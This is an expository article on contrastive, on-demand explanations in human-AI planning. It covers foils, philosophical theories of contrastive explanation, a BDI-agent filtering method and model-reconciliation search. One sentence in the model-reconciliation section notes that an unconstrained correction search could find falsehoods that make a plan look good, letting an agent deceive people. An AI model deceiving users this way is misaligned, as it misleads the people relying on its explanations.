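# Foils and on-demand explanations in human-AI planning

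## Plans, foils and explanations given on request

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Researchers have applied it to Mars rover missions, drilling and firefighting. People who receive these plans often have questions about them, and someone who asks "why this?" tends to have a particular alternative in mind, which researchers call the foil. If somebody asks a delivery robot "why the hallway?" while thinking of the lift, the lift is the foil, and a reply that never mentions it probably won't answer the question. An on-demand explanation is a reply to such a question, rather than one the system gives unprompted.

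### Planning models and plans

A planner works from a planning model, a formal description of the task. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), the model has five parts, M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a set of propositions, such as "the robot has the access card", and a state is the set of propositions that are true at one moment. A is the set of actions, I is the initial state, and G is the goal, which usually fixes only a few propositions. C gives every action a positive cost, which might stand for minutes, money or fuel.

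Each action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which must hold before the agent can take it. It also has effects, in two lists: adds(*a*), the propositions that the action makes true, and dels(*a*), the propositions that it makes false. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to the new state

(*s* \ dels(*a*)) ∪ adds(*a*),

which is the old state minus whatever the action deletes, plus whatever it adds.

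A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the final state satisfies the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no valid plan costs less. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that helps a fire chief plan. It assigns infinite cost to a sequence that breaks a precondition, so one comparison of costs rules out impossible plans as well as costlier ones.

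Real planners do not always find the optimal plan because they have limited time and memory. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) note in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* that planners commonly return one valid plan out of many. Krarup and colleagues also measure cost a little differently, by default as the time from the start of the plan to its end. In their warehouse example two robots work at once, so adding up the durations of all the actions would count some minutes twice.

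A plan lists the actions that lead from one initial state to the goal. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a policy as a rule that gives an action for every state. An agent with a policy therefore still has an action to take if it ends up in an unexpected state.

### The parcel example

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel inside a building. It goes by the hallway, which takes 6 minutes. A user watching it believes that the lift would take 4 minutes and the stairs 5. But the lift needs an access card, which would take the robot 5 minutes to fetch, so that route takes 9 minutes in all, and the stairs are closed.

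| Route | In the robot's planning model | In the user's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Lift | 9 minutes (5 for the card, 4 for the ride) | 4 minutes |
| Stairs | impossible | 5 minutes |

"The robot has the access card" is a precondition of riding the lift. It is false in the initial state, and only fetching the card makes it true. "The stairs are open" is a precondition of taking the stairs. It is also false, and nothing the robot can do will change that. The hallway plan is therefore optimal, but in the user's model it is the worst of the three, so the user asks, "Why not the lift?"

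### Facts and foils

The full question is "why the hallway rather than the lift?", which has the form "why P rather than Q?". P is what the agent did or proposes to do, called the fact, and Q is the foil. A contrastive explanation is an explanation of why the fact holds rather than the foil.

The standard illustration is a story about the American bank robber Willie Sutton, which the philosopher Alan Garfinkel told in 1981 and Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 7* (2017) recounts. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than making an honest living. Sutton's answer explains why he robbed banks rather than, say, corner shops, so it doesn't address the priest's foil.

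The story is apocryphal. A journalist probably made the line up, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Historical Echoes* (2016), and Sutton denied saying it, though he borrowed it for the title of his second memoir. Snopes reports that his own explanation was "Because I enjoyed it", which answers the priest's question. The question "why do you rob banks?" therefore has two foils, each with a different right answer. Garfinkel and other philosophers built a theory of explanation on this observation.

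People seldom spell out the foil, so whoever answers has to infer it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people do this in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, using 200 participants and fifteen short scenes. In one scene, only Frank wants cooler air, it is hotter outside than inside, and the air conditioning works better than the window. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. The questioner might mean "rather than Frank doing it", "rather than leaving it shut" or "rather than turning on the air conditioning".

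One group of participants picked the reading they thought the questioner intended. Three other groups judged the same alternatives, one on what could happen next (before learning what Sally did), one on what was most similar to the actual event, and one on what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead predicted the chosen foil best, accounting for 67% of the variance, against 37% for similarity and 33% for prior expectation. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that the event itself changes what seems surprising. Beforehand, Frank seems the person who will act. Once Sally has acted, a listener supposes that she is hot too, or wants to do Frank a favour, and is now surprised that she chose the window over the air conditioning. The participants only had to choose from a list of three foils, which is easier than thinking of the foil unaided.

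Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same scenes to four language models, none newer than 2025, and found a looser link between a model's judgement of what could have happened instead and the foil it picked. The link accounted for 37% of the variance for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 3% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

In planning, a foil can be a complete alternative plan, but it rarely is. The question "Why not the lift?" is a partial foil because it specifies one action and leaves open what the robot does before and after it. Valmeekam and colleagues define a partial foil as a collection of actions together with a relation that specifies which must come before which. It stands for every plan that includes all those actions in a permitted order. In the parcel example, the lift foil covers the plan the user has in mind, which is to walk up to the lift and ride it, and also the plan of fetching the card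 first. The robot cannot carry out the first plan. It can carry out the second, but that takes 9 minutes.

Chakraborti and colleagues treat a bare "why this plan?" as contrastive too, with all other plans as its implicit foil. Under their test, a satisfactory answer must let the person verify either that the foil does not solve the problem, or that it does but is no better than the proposed plan. "Better" may refer to cost or to preferences.

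"Why not the lift?" is a different question from "what would happen if you took the lift?". Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, calls the second counterfactual because it is a hypothetical about something the agent did not do. A contrastive question, such as the first, asks why the agent did something and includes an alternative to narrow the question.

### Where the question comes from

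People ask for explanations when behaviour does not fit their model of the agent, even when the behaviour is good. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who makes an optimal chess move, which would baffle anyone watching.

In planning, the mismatch has two sources, which both Krarup and colleagues and Chakraborti and colleagues separate. The user may have a wrong model, as in the parcel example, where the user does not know about the access card but reasons correctly that 4 minutes is less than 6. Or the user may have the right model but not have worked out what follows from it. This would happen in the parcel example if the user knew about the card, the 5 minutes and the closed stairs, but had never added the 5 to the 4. That user may ask the same question in exactly the same words.

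The answer should depend on what the user already knows. A user with the wrong model needs to be told that the lift requires a card and that the card is 5 minutes away. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) used the term model reconciliation for supplying such corrections until the plan makes sense. A user who already knows about the card needs the sum worked out. The sum is trivial with three routes, but a model with many actions and constraints can have consequences that no one will work out by hand, and then knowing every rule in it does not help much.

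Krarup and colleagues put the disagreement into a formula. Each party has a planning model Π and a planning capability ℂ, which is a function that takes a model and returns a plan. The human H and the planner P disagree when

ℂᴴ(Πᴴ) ≠ ℂᴾ(Πᴾ).

The two sides can differ because their models differ, their capabilities differ, or both. A human's capability includes patience, the effort the person is willing to spend on the problem. The function can return nothing, which covers the user who has no plan of their own and is just looking around.

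The formula does not require the human to be wrong. The planner may have stopped at a plan that is valid but not optimal, or its model may be out of date. If the building manager had reopened the stairs that morning without updating the robot's model, the user's 5-minute route would be possible and the question would have exposed a fault in the plan. The user and the planner may also have different preferences. Smith, a planning researcher at NASA, argued in 2012 that questions about mission plans often come from such differences.

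Users still ask questions after everyone agrees on the model. Krarup and colleagues describe a project to automate drilling in which users first asked general questions to check that the model was correct. As they came to trust it, they asked about the purpose of specific actions and the alternatives to them.

A system asked "why not the lift?" cannot tell from the words alone which source it is dealing with. Valmeekam and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the system has the user's model in advance, which is a strong assumption. Krarup and colleagues do not assume this, but they require a shared vocabulary, so that any action or object the user names is also in the planner's model.

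### Asked for or volunteered

Most explanation methods are on-demand, meaning that they respond to a person's question, as Gervasio, Myers and colleagues observed in *Explanation to Avert Surprise* (2018). They proposed a proactive approach, in which the agent anticipates that its next action will surprise a teammate and explains it first, without being asked. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of the field, describes the trigger in their framework as an action that departs from the agent's past behaviour, or that would look unusual or contrary to the plan. If the parcel robot had always used the lift until someone fitted a card reader, its first trip down the hallway would trigger an explanation.

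Some authors also use timing to distinguish requested explanations from proactive ones. Zhu and Williams (2020) contrast explanations that a robot gives on request after acting with proactive ones that it gives beforehand. In driving, too, the request tends to come afterwards. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), another review, describes passengers who ask because the car has done something unexpected and they can see no cause for it on the road. But a user can also question a plan on a screen before the robot has moved, so who starts the exchange is a safer criterion than timing. This matters in practice because a user who asks a question supplies the fact to be explained and often a foil, both of which an agent that speaks first has to guess.

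### Planning with a person in charge

Much of the research on foils assumes a collaborative setting. The system proposes a plan, the person questions it, and the system answers and revises the plan if necessary. The person is responsible for the outcome. In Valmeekam and colleagues' scenario, a fire chief plans the response to a fire in Tempe, Arizona. The chief can reject any suggestion, build a foil by picking actions from a list or speaking them aloud, and then ask for either an explanation or a new plan closer to the foil.

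The foil shows what the person does not understand and also hints at what the person wants. Valmeekam and colleagues deliberately let the chief keep a higher-cost plan because the chief may have preferences the model lacks. Similarly, in the parcel example, a user who learns that the lift takes 9 minutes might still choose it, perhaps because a meeting is going on in the hallway. The explanation would still have served its purpose by showing that this choice takes 3 minutes longer.

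Smith's *Planning as an Iterative Process* (2012) made the general case for iterative planning using rover missions, where planning starts before anyone has fully settled the goals and preferences. Krarup and colleagues call the resulting back-and-forth "plan negotiation". It ends when the user is satisfied with a plan, which can happen without anyone changing their mind if the user rejects the planner's plan in favor of their own.

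In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) describe a recent version in which the user picks a set of goals at each round, marks some of them as compulsory and gets a sample plan if one exists. The user can then ask questions in ordinary language, which a language model translates into a formal query for the planning software. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to formulate questions, asked only a narrow range of them and used the explanations less than intended, so Fouilhé and colleagues added a component that suggests questions.

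## How the foil decides which reasons are relevant

Many facts help explain the parcel robot's trip down the hallway: the parcel has to arrive, the hallway is open, the battery is charged, the stairs are closed and the lift needs a card. Someone who asks "why not the lift?" needs to know only that the lift needs a card and how many minutes fetching it would add. Philosophers in the 1980s tried to say exactly what makes that reason relevant and the others irrelevant.

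Garfinkel concluded from the Willie Sutton story that an explanation explains something only relative to a set of alternatives, a thesis he called explanatory relativity. If the alternatives change, a good explanation can become useless even though it is still true.

### The parts of a why-question

The most detailed version of this idea comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a chapter of the book *The Scientific Image*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, so that a theory of explanation has to begin with a theory of such questions. A why-question Q has three parts:

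Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩.

Pₖ is the topic, the thing to be explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason.

Someone in a power station might ask, "Why is this conductor warped?" The contrast class might contain the other conductors, or it might contain this conductor keeping its shape. In either case, the person may want to know which events led to the warping, or which standing conditions made it possible, such as a strong magnetic field. They may even want to know what the warping is for, perhaps because they wrongly think somebody designed it that way. These differences are all in R. The contrast class and R can also vary together. Someone might wonder what circumstances led Adam to eat the apple rather than a pear (Eve offered him an apple), and also what motive led him to eat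 it rather than refuse.

A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true exactly when the topic Pₖ is true, every other member of the contrast class X is false and A is true. It counts as an answer only if A bears the relevance relation R to the topic and the contrast class. A why-question therefore presupposes that the topic is true, that its rivals are false and that some relevant A is true. If Peter and Paul both have a disease, the right response to "Why does Peter have it rather than Paul?" is to point out that Paul has it too. Winikoff similarly allows a software agent to answer "why did you do X?" with "I didn't" if it never performed the action.

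Van Fraassen then grades the remaining answers. One test is how probable A is on the accepted background knowledge. Another is how A compares with other available answers, since a better answer can make a worse one irrelevant. The contrast class matters most for a third test, how far A favours the topic over its rivals. Van Fraassen imagines ten leading candidates, including the topic, each with a probability of 0.099. After the answer, the topic's probability is 0.090 and its rivals have fallen to a small fraction of that. The answer still counts in the topic's favour, even though it makes the topic slightly less likely, because the topic is now far more probable than its rivals.

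The weak spot in van Fraassen's account is the relation R, because he lets the context supply it and puts hardly any limits on what it may be. The philosophers Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that without such limits anything can explain anything, given a suitable relation, and that adding them would commit van Fraassen to an objective standard of explanation, which he wanted to avoid. The objection has less force for a planner because the planning model fixes R. A proposition can be a reason for or against a plan only if it affects whether the plan works, what it costs or how well it satisfies a preference.

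### Causes that make a difference

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history is too large to give in full. The causes of a car crash include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, but also the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. People who ask why therefore need ways to indicate which part they want, and one way is to name a foil. Someone who asks a contrastive question is asking for the information that distinguishes the actual history from the one the foil would have had.

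Lewis gives the example of his trip to Melbourne in 1979. Asked why he went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, he would answer that Monash University had invited him. Another cause of the trip was that he liked places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains, but this would be the wrong answer because it would equally have been a cause of a trip to any of the others. Stressing a word can imply a contrast without an explicit "rather than". Asked why he *flew* to Brisbane, Lewis would leave out his reasons for going there and mention only that he had too little time for the train.

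The philosopher Peter Lipton thought Lewis's test was too weak. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still be part of the history of his going to Melbourne and not of his going to Oxford. It would therefore pass the test, but it would no longer explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. In "Contrastive Explanation" (1990), Lipton proposed replacing the test with the difference condition, which says that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. An event corresponds if it would bear roughly the same relation to Q as the cause bears to P. Oxford's invitation would correspond to Monash's, so if Lewis had received both, neither would explain his choice.

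Lipton's test case, a standard one in the literature, is paresis, a late complication of syphilis that only a few patients develop. Jones has paresis and Smith does not, and the question is why Jones rather than Smith developed it.

1. P is Jones's getting paresis, and one of its causes is Jones's syphilis.
2. Q is Smith's getting paresis. The corresponding event would be Smith's having syphilis.
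3. Smith never had syphilis, so the corresponding event is absent.
4. Jones's syphilis therefore explains why Jones rather than Smith got paresis.

If we compare Jones with Doe, who also had syphilis but never developed paresis, instead of with Smith, Step 3 fails. Jones's syphilis doesn't explain why he developed paresis and Doe didn't. A contrastive explanation also need not make the fact probable. Most people with syphilis never get paresis, so no doctor could have predicted Jones's paresis from his syphilis.

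Lipton's *Making a Difference* asks why a spark normally explains a fire when the oxygen, which was just as necessary, does not. If the foil is no fire, the oxygen doesn't explain the difference because it would have been there even if nothing had burned. This account gives changes no special status, unlike the suggestion that the spark explains the fire because it is a change and the oxygen is a standing condition. With a different foil, the oxygen can be the explanation. If a technician makes identical sparks in two chambers, one full of air and the other pumped empty, and only the first catches fire, the difference is explained by the oxygen rather than the spark.

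### A structural version

The computer scientist Tim Miller formalized the contrastive theory in 2018 using structural causal models. A structural model M consists of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. A context *u* sets the background variables, and the equations then determine the rest. The notation (M, *u*) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that situation. Roughly, X = *x* is a cause of φ if both are true and a different value of X would have made φ false, perhaps with some other variables held fixed. A partial cause is one component of a cause.

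Miller replaced the single cause and the single effect with pairs. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates the resulting definition, in which the pair ⟨X = *x*, X = *x*′⟩ is a contrastive cause of the fact φ and the foil ψ if X = *x* is a partial cause of φ, ψ is false, and X = *x*′ would have been a partial cause of ψ under some hypothetical change to the situation. The values *x* and *x*′ must also differ, which is Lipton's difference condition again. Besch and Gerstenberg express the same structure as "E rather than E′ because of C rather than C′."

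In the parcel example, if the lift needs a card, it takes 9 minutes and the robot chooses the hallway. If it doesn't need a card, it takes 4 minutes and the robot chooses the lift. The card requirement is therefore a contrastive cause of the robot choosing the hallway rather than the lift. The closed stairs are not a contrastive cause, because they are closed in both cases.

Whether a cause counts as an explanation also depends on what the listener knows. Miller represents this knowledge as a set K of contexts that the listener considers possible. In every context in K, the fact must be true and the foil false, which means that the listener accepts what happened. The pair must be a contrastive cause in every context in K where X = *x* holds. K must also include a context where X = *x* is true and one where it is false, so that the answer is news to the listener. This last condition formalizes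 Lewis's point that an explanation can fail by being "stale news". It rules out telling a user about the card if they already know about it and just haven't added up the minutes.

These conditions fit a listener who is unsure better than a user who is certain that the lift needs no card. In every context that user considers possible, the robot should have taken the lift, so the user has to give up a belief before the explanation can work.

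The foils discussed so far are events that did not happen, which Miller calls counterfactual. In the bi-factual case, the foil did happen, but on another occasion, as in "Why did you take the hallway today, when you took the lift yesterday?" The robot can compare what happened on the two days and answer with the difference, for example that it was already carrying the card yesterday. This may well be the easier question for a system with a log, because there is no record of a counterfactual foil and the system has to work out what would have happened.

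Miller built on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of explanation, which gives odd results in several standard examples and which Halpern later revised. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* shows that Miller's definition has the same problems, and fixes them by substituting newer definitions while keeping the pairs.

### Two objections

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that this machinery is unnecessary, because "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?". *Some Reduction Theorems on "Why?" Questions*, a set of university notes on the debate, describes the reduction as adding to the topic the denial of every other member of the contrast class. The notes concede that the two questions sound synonymous. Several other philosophers, including David-Hillel Ruben and John Carroll, have also tried to reduce contrastive explanation to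 the ordinary kind.

Lipton replied with cases like paresis. Explaining "Jones got paresis and Smith did not" requires explaining both halves. Smith did not get paresis because he never had syphilis, but Jones's syphilis hardly explains why Jones did, since most people with syphilis never develop paresis. Yet the fact that only Jones had syphilis does explain why Jones rather than Smith got paresis, so the contrast cannot be the same thing as the conjunction.

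Temple could reply that this sets too high a standard for explanation. By Lewis's more generous standard, Jones's syphilis does explain the paresis, because citing it gives information about the paresis's causal history. But on that standard, a fact can help to answer the "and not" question without helping to answer the "rather than" question. Lewis's fondness for trains now helps to explain "Melbourne and not Oxford", since it helps to explain the first half, but it still doesn't help to explain "Melbourne rather than Oxford". For anyone building a system, this difference matters more than whether the two sentences are synonyms in English. A program that took Temple's reading literally would explain the whole of P every time, including everything P shares with Q.

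The other objection is that some why-questions have no foil. Lewis distinguished plain why-questions from contrastive ones, and Lipton agreed that both exist. The usual reply, also found in the notes, is that a plain question has not-P as its default foil, so "Why did Rex see the film?" means "Why did Rex see the film rather than not see it?" Van Fraassen's favouring test then simplifies to whether A makes P more probable.

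This reply preserves the thesis that every why-question is contrastive, but it has two drawbacks. First, it may change the question. Lewis held that a chance event, such as the decay of an atom, has a causal history that one can describe, so "why did it decay?" has an answer, but "why did it decay rather than not?" has none, because nothing in the history distinguishes the two outcomes. If Lewis is right, adding "rather than not" changes the question. Second, even where it doesn't, a foil as broad as not-P excludes very little. Chakraborti and colleagues' reading of "why this plan?" as "rather than any other plan" shares this second drawback, because it leaves the system with every alternative to address.

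A planner can face a small version of the chance problem. Suppose the hallway and the lift both took 6 minutes and the robot picked the hallway at random. It could still explain why it took the hallway, because the route reaches the goal and no route is faster. But if asked why it took the hallway rather than the lift, the honest answer would be that there was no reason.

### When the thing explained is a choice

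Most of the philosophical theory is about events and their causes, whereas a plan is a choice that a person or program made for reasons. Part of the theory carries over directly, and some of its examples are already choices, such as Lewis's trips to Melbourne and Brisbane. Hilton (1991), a psychologist, discusses another choice, the American decision to drop the atomic bomb. The war between the United States and Japan was a necessary condition for that decision. But the two countries would also have been at war if the bomb had not been dropped, so the war is part of the background and doesn't explain why the United States dropped the bomb rather than not dropping it.

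Reasons for a choice often concern the future. Van Fraassen tells a story about a tower that casts its shadow over a terrace. Its owner, a chevalier, explains the shadow by the tower's height, as a physicist would. A maid says he built the tower that high so that its shadow would cover the terrace, where he had once declared his love to a woman he later killed. If the maid is right, the shadow explains the height. A planning agent's goals routinely explain its actions in the same way. A robot goes down a hallway because of a delivery it has not made yet.

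Under the difference condition, a reason is something present in one option and absent from the other. This suits reasons of validity, such as answering "why not the stairs?" by saying that the hallway is open and the stairs are not. It suits cost less well because both routes have a cost, so the reason is a comparison between them, such as 6 minutes against 9. Preference adds a complication because the ranking belongs to whoever is choosing, so a user can understand the robot's ranking without sharing it.

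*Ethics and Contrastivism*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how philosophers have applied contrastivism to reasons. On this view, a consideration can only be a reason to do one thing rather than another. In the parcel example, "the lift needs a card" is a reason to take the hallway rather than the lift, but not a reason to take the hallway rather than the stairs.

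Which kind of reason matters depends partly on what the user and the planner already share. Krarup and colleagues assume that both start from essentially the same actions, objects, initial state and goal, so they can disagree only about constraints, preferences and how to measure a plan's quality.

### The foil as a filter

Winikoff's 2026 method turns the theory into a procedure for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are software agents that choose actions by combining what they believe with what they want. A goal-plan tree can represent such an agent's behaviour. Its leaves are actions, each with preconditions and effects, and its other nodes are goals. The children of an AND node are steps towards the goal, all of which are required, either in a fixed sequence or in any order. The children of an OR node are different ways of reaching the goal. Only one is required, and each can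 have conditions that must hold before the agent may select it.

In the running example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen's coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. The agent can get decent coffee from a colleague, Ann, but only if she is in her office. The shop's coffee is good but costs money. This time, Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there.

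Winikoff builds explanations out of three kinds of factor:

- **Desires** are the goals above the action in the tree. The method leaves out OR nodes, since "I want coffee" is less informative than "I want kitchen coffee".
- **Beliefs** are conditions that made the action possible or ruled out other options. They include the preconditions of the action and of earlier actions, except for those that an earlier step was bound to bring about. Nobody needs to hear that the agent was at the shop if it has just walked there.
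- **Valuings** are preferences. If an option was available and the agent passed it over, the agent valued it less than the one it chose.

The kind of OR node determines what the method reports about rejected options. If the agent may choose freely, the method reports which options were unavailable and which ones the agent valued less. If the agent has to try the options in order, the method reports only that the earlier ones failed. If the options exclude each other, the method leaves out the rejected ones because the chosen option's condition already implies that they failed.

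Without a foil, the question "Why did you fetch your own card?" produces six factors. Naming a foil narrows them down. The method drops every goal above both the fact and the foil, along with the conditions attached to it, but keeps the lowest OR node they share, because that is where the agent decided between them. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff bases this on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. Someone who asks about X is signalling that X was the first thing they did not expect, and so does not question what came before.

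With the foil "rather than a colleague's card", the two branches separate at the goal of getting a staff card. Everything above that goal drops out, leaving two factors. The table compares this with the result of applying the same rules to a different foil, going to the shop.

| Factor | Kind | No foil | Foil: a colleague's card | Foil: going to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants kitchen coffee | Desire | yes | no | yes |
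| Has its own card | Belief | yes | yes | yes |
| A staff card is available | Belief | yes | no | yes |
| Ann is not in her office | Belief | yes | no | yes |
| Prefers its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | yes | yes | yes |
| Prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | yes | no | yes |
| **Total** | | **6** | **2** | **6** |

The shop option branches off at the top of the tree, so the fact and the foil share only the goal of getting coffee. That goal was never in the explanation, so the filter removes nothing. The answer still includes Ann's absence, although she would also have been absent if the agent had gone to the shop. Lewis or Lipton would have excluded that reason. The method is therefore less strict than the theory behind it, and how many reasons it removes depends on how far down the tree the two options diverge.

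Valuings also don't give the full reason for a preference. "Prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee" leaves out the fact that the shop charges. Winikoff notes that adding value effects to the tree, as earlier work did, would let the agent explain the preference more precisely. The parcel robot could then report 6 minutes against 9 instead of only a ranking.

### When nobody names the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg's participants dealt with an unstated foil by inferring the likeliest one. Winikoff's method makes no such guess. It lists all the valid foils, works out the contrastive explanation for each and takes the union. Writing E(X/F) for the factors that explain X rather than F, and vf(X) for the valid foils of X, the answer is

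E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/F), over every F in vf(X).

The answer therefore omits a factor only if it is irrelevant to every valid foil. This is the cautious choice, because the answer will include everything the method would have given for the foil the person had in mind, provided that foil is on the list. But the answer can be long. The valid foils for the agent's card are a colleague's card, Ann's office and the shop. Each of the six factors is relevant to at least one of these, so the filter removes none of them.

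Ideally, a valid foil F would be any action the agent could have performed in place of X but didn't. Checking that would mean searching through possible sequences of actions, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. X and F must lie under a common OR node, and each must be a possible first action of its own branch. Under this test, getting coffee in the kitchen has no valid foils because it is the last step of its branch. A user who wonders "why get coffee in the kitchen rather than the shop?" would have to ask instead about the agent going for its card. People may not think of the question that way, so an interface would need to translate it for them.

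### The test on random trees

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations usually are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, with two to five children under every goal. These settings roughly matched a 22-node tree from an earlier study of explainable agents. For every action in every tree, a program constructed a run in which the agent performed that action, then counted the factors in the full explanation and in the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

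Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stopped growing, so the gap in length widened as full explanations got longer. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a competition for agent programs, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

The rule for valid foils probably explains part of this result. An action deep in a large tree is often not the first step of the higher branches it belongs to, so its only valid foils are close by, where the filter removes the most. The test also weighted every valid foil equally, though people may ask more often about the big decisions near the top. It measured only questions that named a foil, not the union that the method uses when the foil is unstated.

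The number of factors measures only the length of an answer. Winikoff tested how useful people find the answers in a separate experiment with human participants.

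## Answering a foil by correcting the questioner's model

Winikoff's method uses only the agent's own goals and beliefs, so everyone who names the same foil gets the same answer. But people who ask "why not the lift?" may be wrong about different things. One may not know that the lift has a card reader, while another may know about the reader but think the robot already has a card. Model reconciliation instead compares the agent's planning model with the user's and corrects as few of the user's beliefs as possible.

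### A search through corrections

Chakraborti and colleagues, who introduced this approach in 2017, break a planning model M into a set of statements, Γ(M). Each statement gives one fact about the task, for example that a proposition is true at the start, or that an action has a certain precondition, effect or cost. A correction adds one statement to the user's model or removes one from it, and must bring that model closer to the agent's. Without that rule, the search could find falsehoods that make the plan look good, and Chakraborti and colleagues note that an agent could use such a search to deceive people.

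The search starts with the user's model and tries sets of corrections to it, from smallest to largest. For each set, it finds an optimal plan in the corrected model, and it stops when the agent's plan is equally good.

In the parcel example, suppose the user knows that the robot could fetch an access card in 5 minutes, but not that the lift requires one. The user also believes that the stairs are open. The two models then differ in two statements, which gives four possible sets of corrections:

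| Corrections made | Hallway | Lift | Stairs | Best route in the user's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | Lift |
| The lift needs a card | 6 minutes | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | Stairs |
| The stairs are closed | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | impossible | Lift |
| Both | 6 minutes | 9 minutes | impossible | Hallway |

With *n* differences between the models, there can be 2ⁿ sets of corrections, and testing each one means solving a planning problem. Chakraborti and colleagues speed this up by first trying corrections to actions that appear in the agent's plan or in the plan that currently looks best to the user. Even so, in one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three statements and almost two hours when they differed in ten. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) reports average times of 0.2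 to 0.4 seconds on five benchmark domains, but its problems were easier, with answers averaging fewer than two corrections.

### Complete and contrastive answers

The search above finds a minimally complete explanation. Write π* for the agent's plan, Mᴴ for the user's model, Mᴴ + E for that model after a set of corrections E, C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The minimally complete explanation is the smallest E such that

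C(π*, Mᴴ + E) = C*(Mᴴ + E).

The agent's plan is optimal in the corrected model, even compared with plans the user has not thought of. The explanation therefore answers "why this plan rather than any other?" In the parcel example, the explanation needs both corrections.

A minimally contrastive explanation only has to deal with the foil. If Π is the set of plans that the foil covers, Sreedharan and colleagues define it as the smallest E such that

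C(π*, Mᴴ + E) ≤ C(π′, Mᴴ + E) for every π′ in Π.

For "why not the lift?", the card correction is enough because it raises the lift's time to 9 minutes. A complete explanation is always enough too, so the contrastive explanation is never longer than the complete one.

After the shorter answer, the user knows about the card and the stairs look like the best route, so they may well ask "why not the stairs?" and receive the other correction. Sreedharan and colleagues expect this kind of exchange, with a new foil after each answer. A user who never considered the stairs doesn't receive a correction they didn't need.

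Valmeekam and colleagues use a slightly different condition in RADAR-X, their system for the fire chief. They compare the foil's cost in the corrected user's model with the cost of the best plan in the agent's model, Mᴿ:

C(π′, Mᴴ + E) ≥ C*(Mᴿ) for every π′ in Π.

The difference matters when the user is wrong about the agent's plan. Suppose the user thinks the hallway takes 10 minutes, when it actually takes 6. Telling them about the card raises their estimate for the lift to 9 minutes. That meets this condition because 9 is more than the hallway's true time, but the user still thinks the lift is a minute faster. Sreedharan and colleagues' version would also require correcting the user's estimate for the hallway.

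Either kind of answer can stop working when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Its tuck action does both, but the user knows none of this and wonders why the robot tucks. The minimally complete explanation is a single correction, that moving requires a tucked arm. If the user later learns that moving also requires crouching, the plan stops making sense to them, because they still don't know that tucking makes the robot crouch.

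An explanation is monotonic if learning more about the agent's model cannot invalidate it. For Fetch, the smallest monotonic explanation has two corrections: tucking makes the robot crouch, and moving requires crouching. In four block-stacking problems where the agent's and questioner's models differed in ten statements, monotonic explanations had three to five corrections, compared with two or three for complete explanations.

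Complete explanations also require the agent to know that its plan is optimal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans. Hybrid systems combine discrete actions with continuous change, and the paper notes that optimal planning for them is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. Comparing a plan with one fully specified alternative is easier because it requires only the cost of each.

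### How RADAR-X refutes a partial foil

A partial foil can cover a huge number of plans, so a system cannot check them one by one. RADAR-X instead tries to show that none of them can work. It assumes that the chief and the system agree on the initial state and the goal, so that they can disagree only about actions. The procedure has four steps:

1. The chief chooses the foil's actions and their order.
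2. The system compiles the foil into the user's model, producing a new model whose valid plans are exactly those that include the chosen actions in a permitted order. One way to do this is to give each foil action a marker that becomes true when the agent takes that action in its turn, and to add all the markers to the goal.
3. The system tests whether the compiled model still has a valid plan. At first it normally does, since the chief believes that the foil would work.
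4. The system searches through sets of corrections until it finds one that leaves the compiled model with no valid plan. Those corrections are the explanation.

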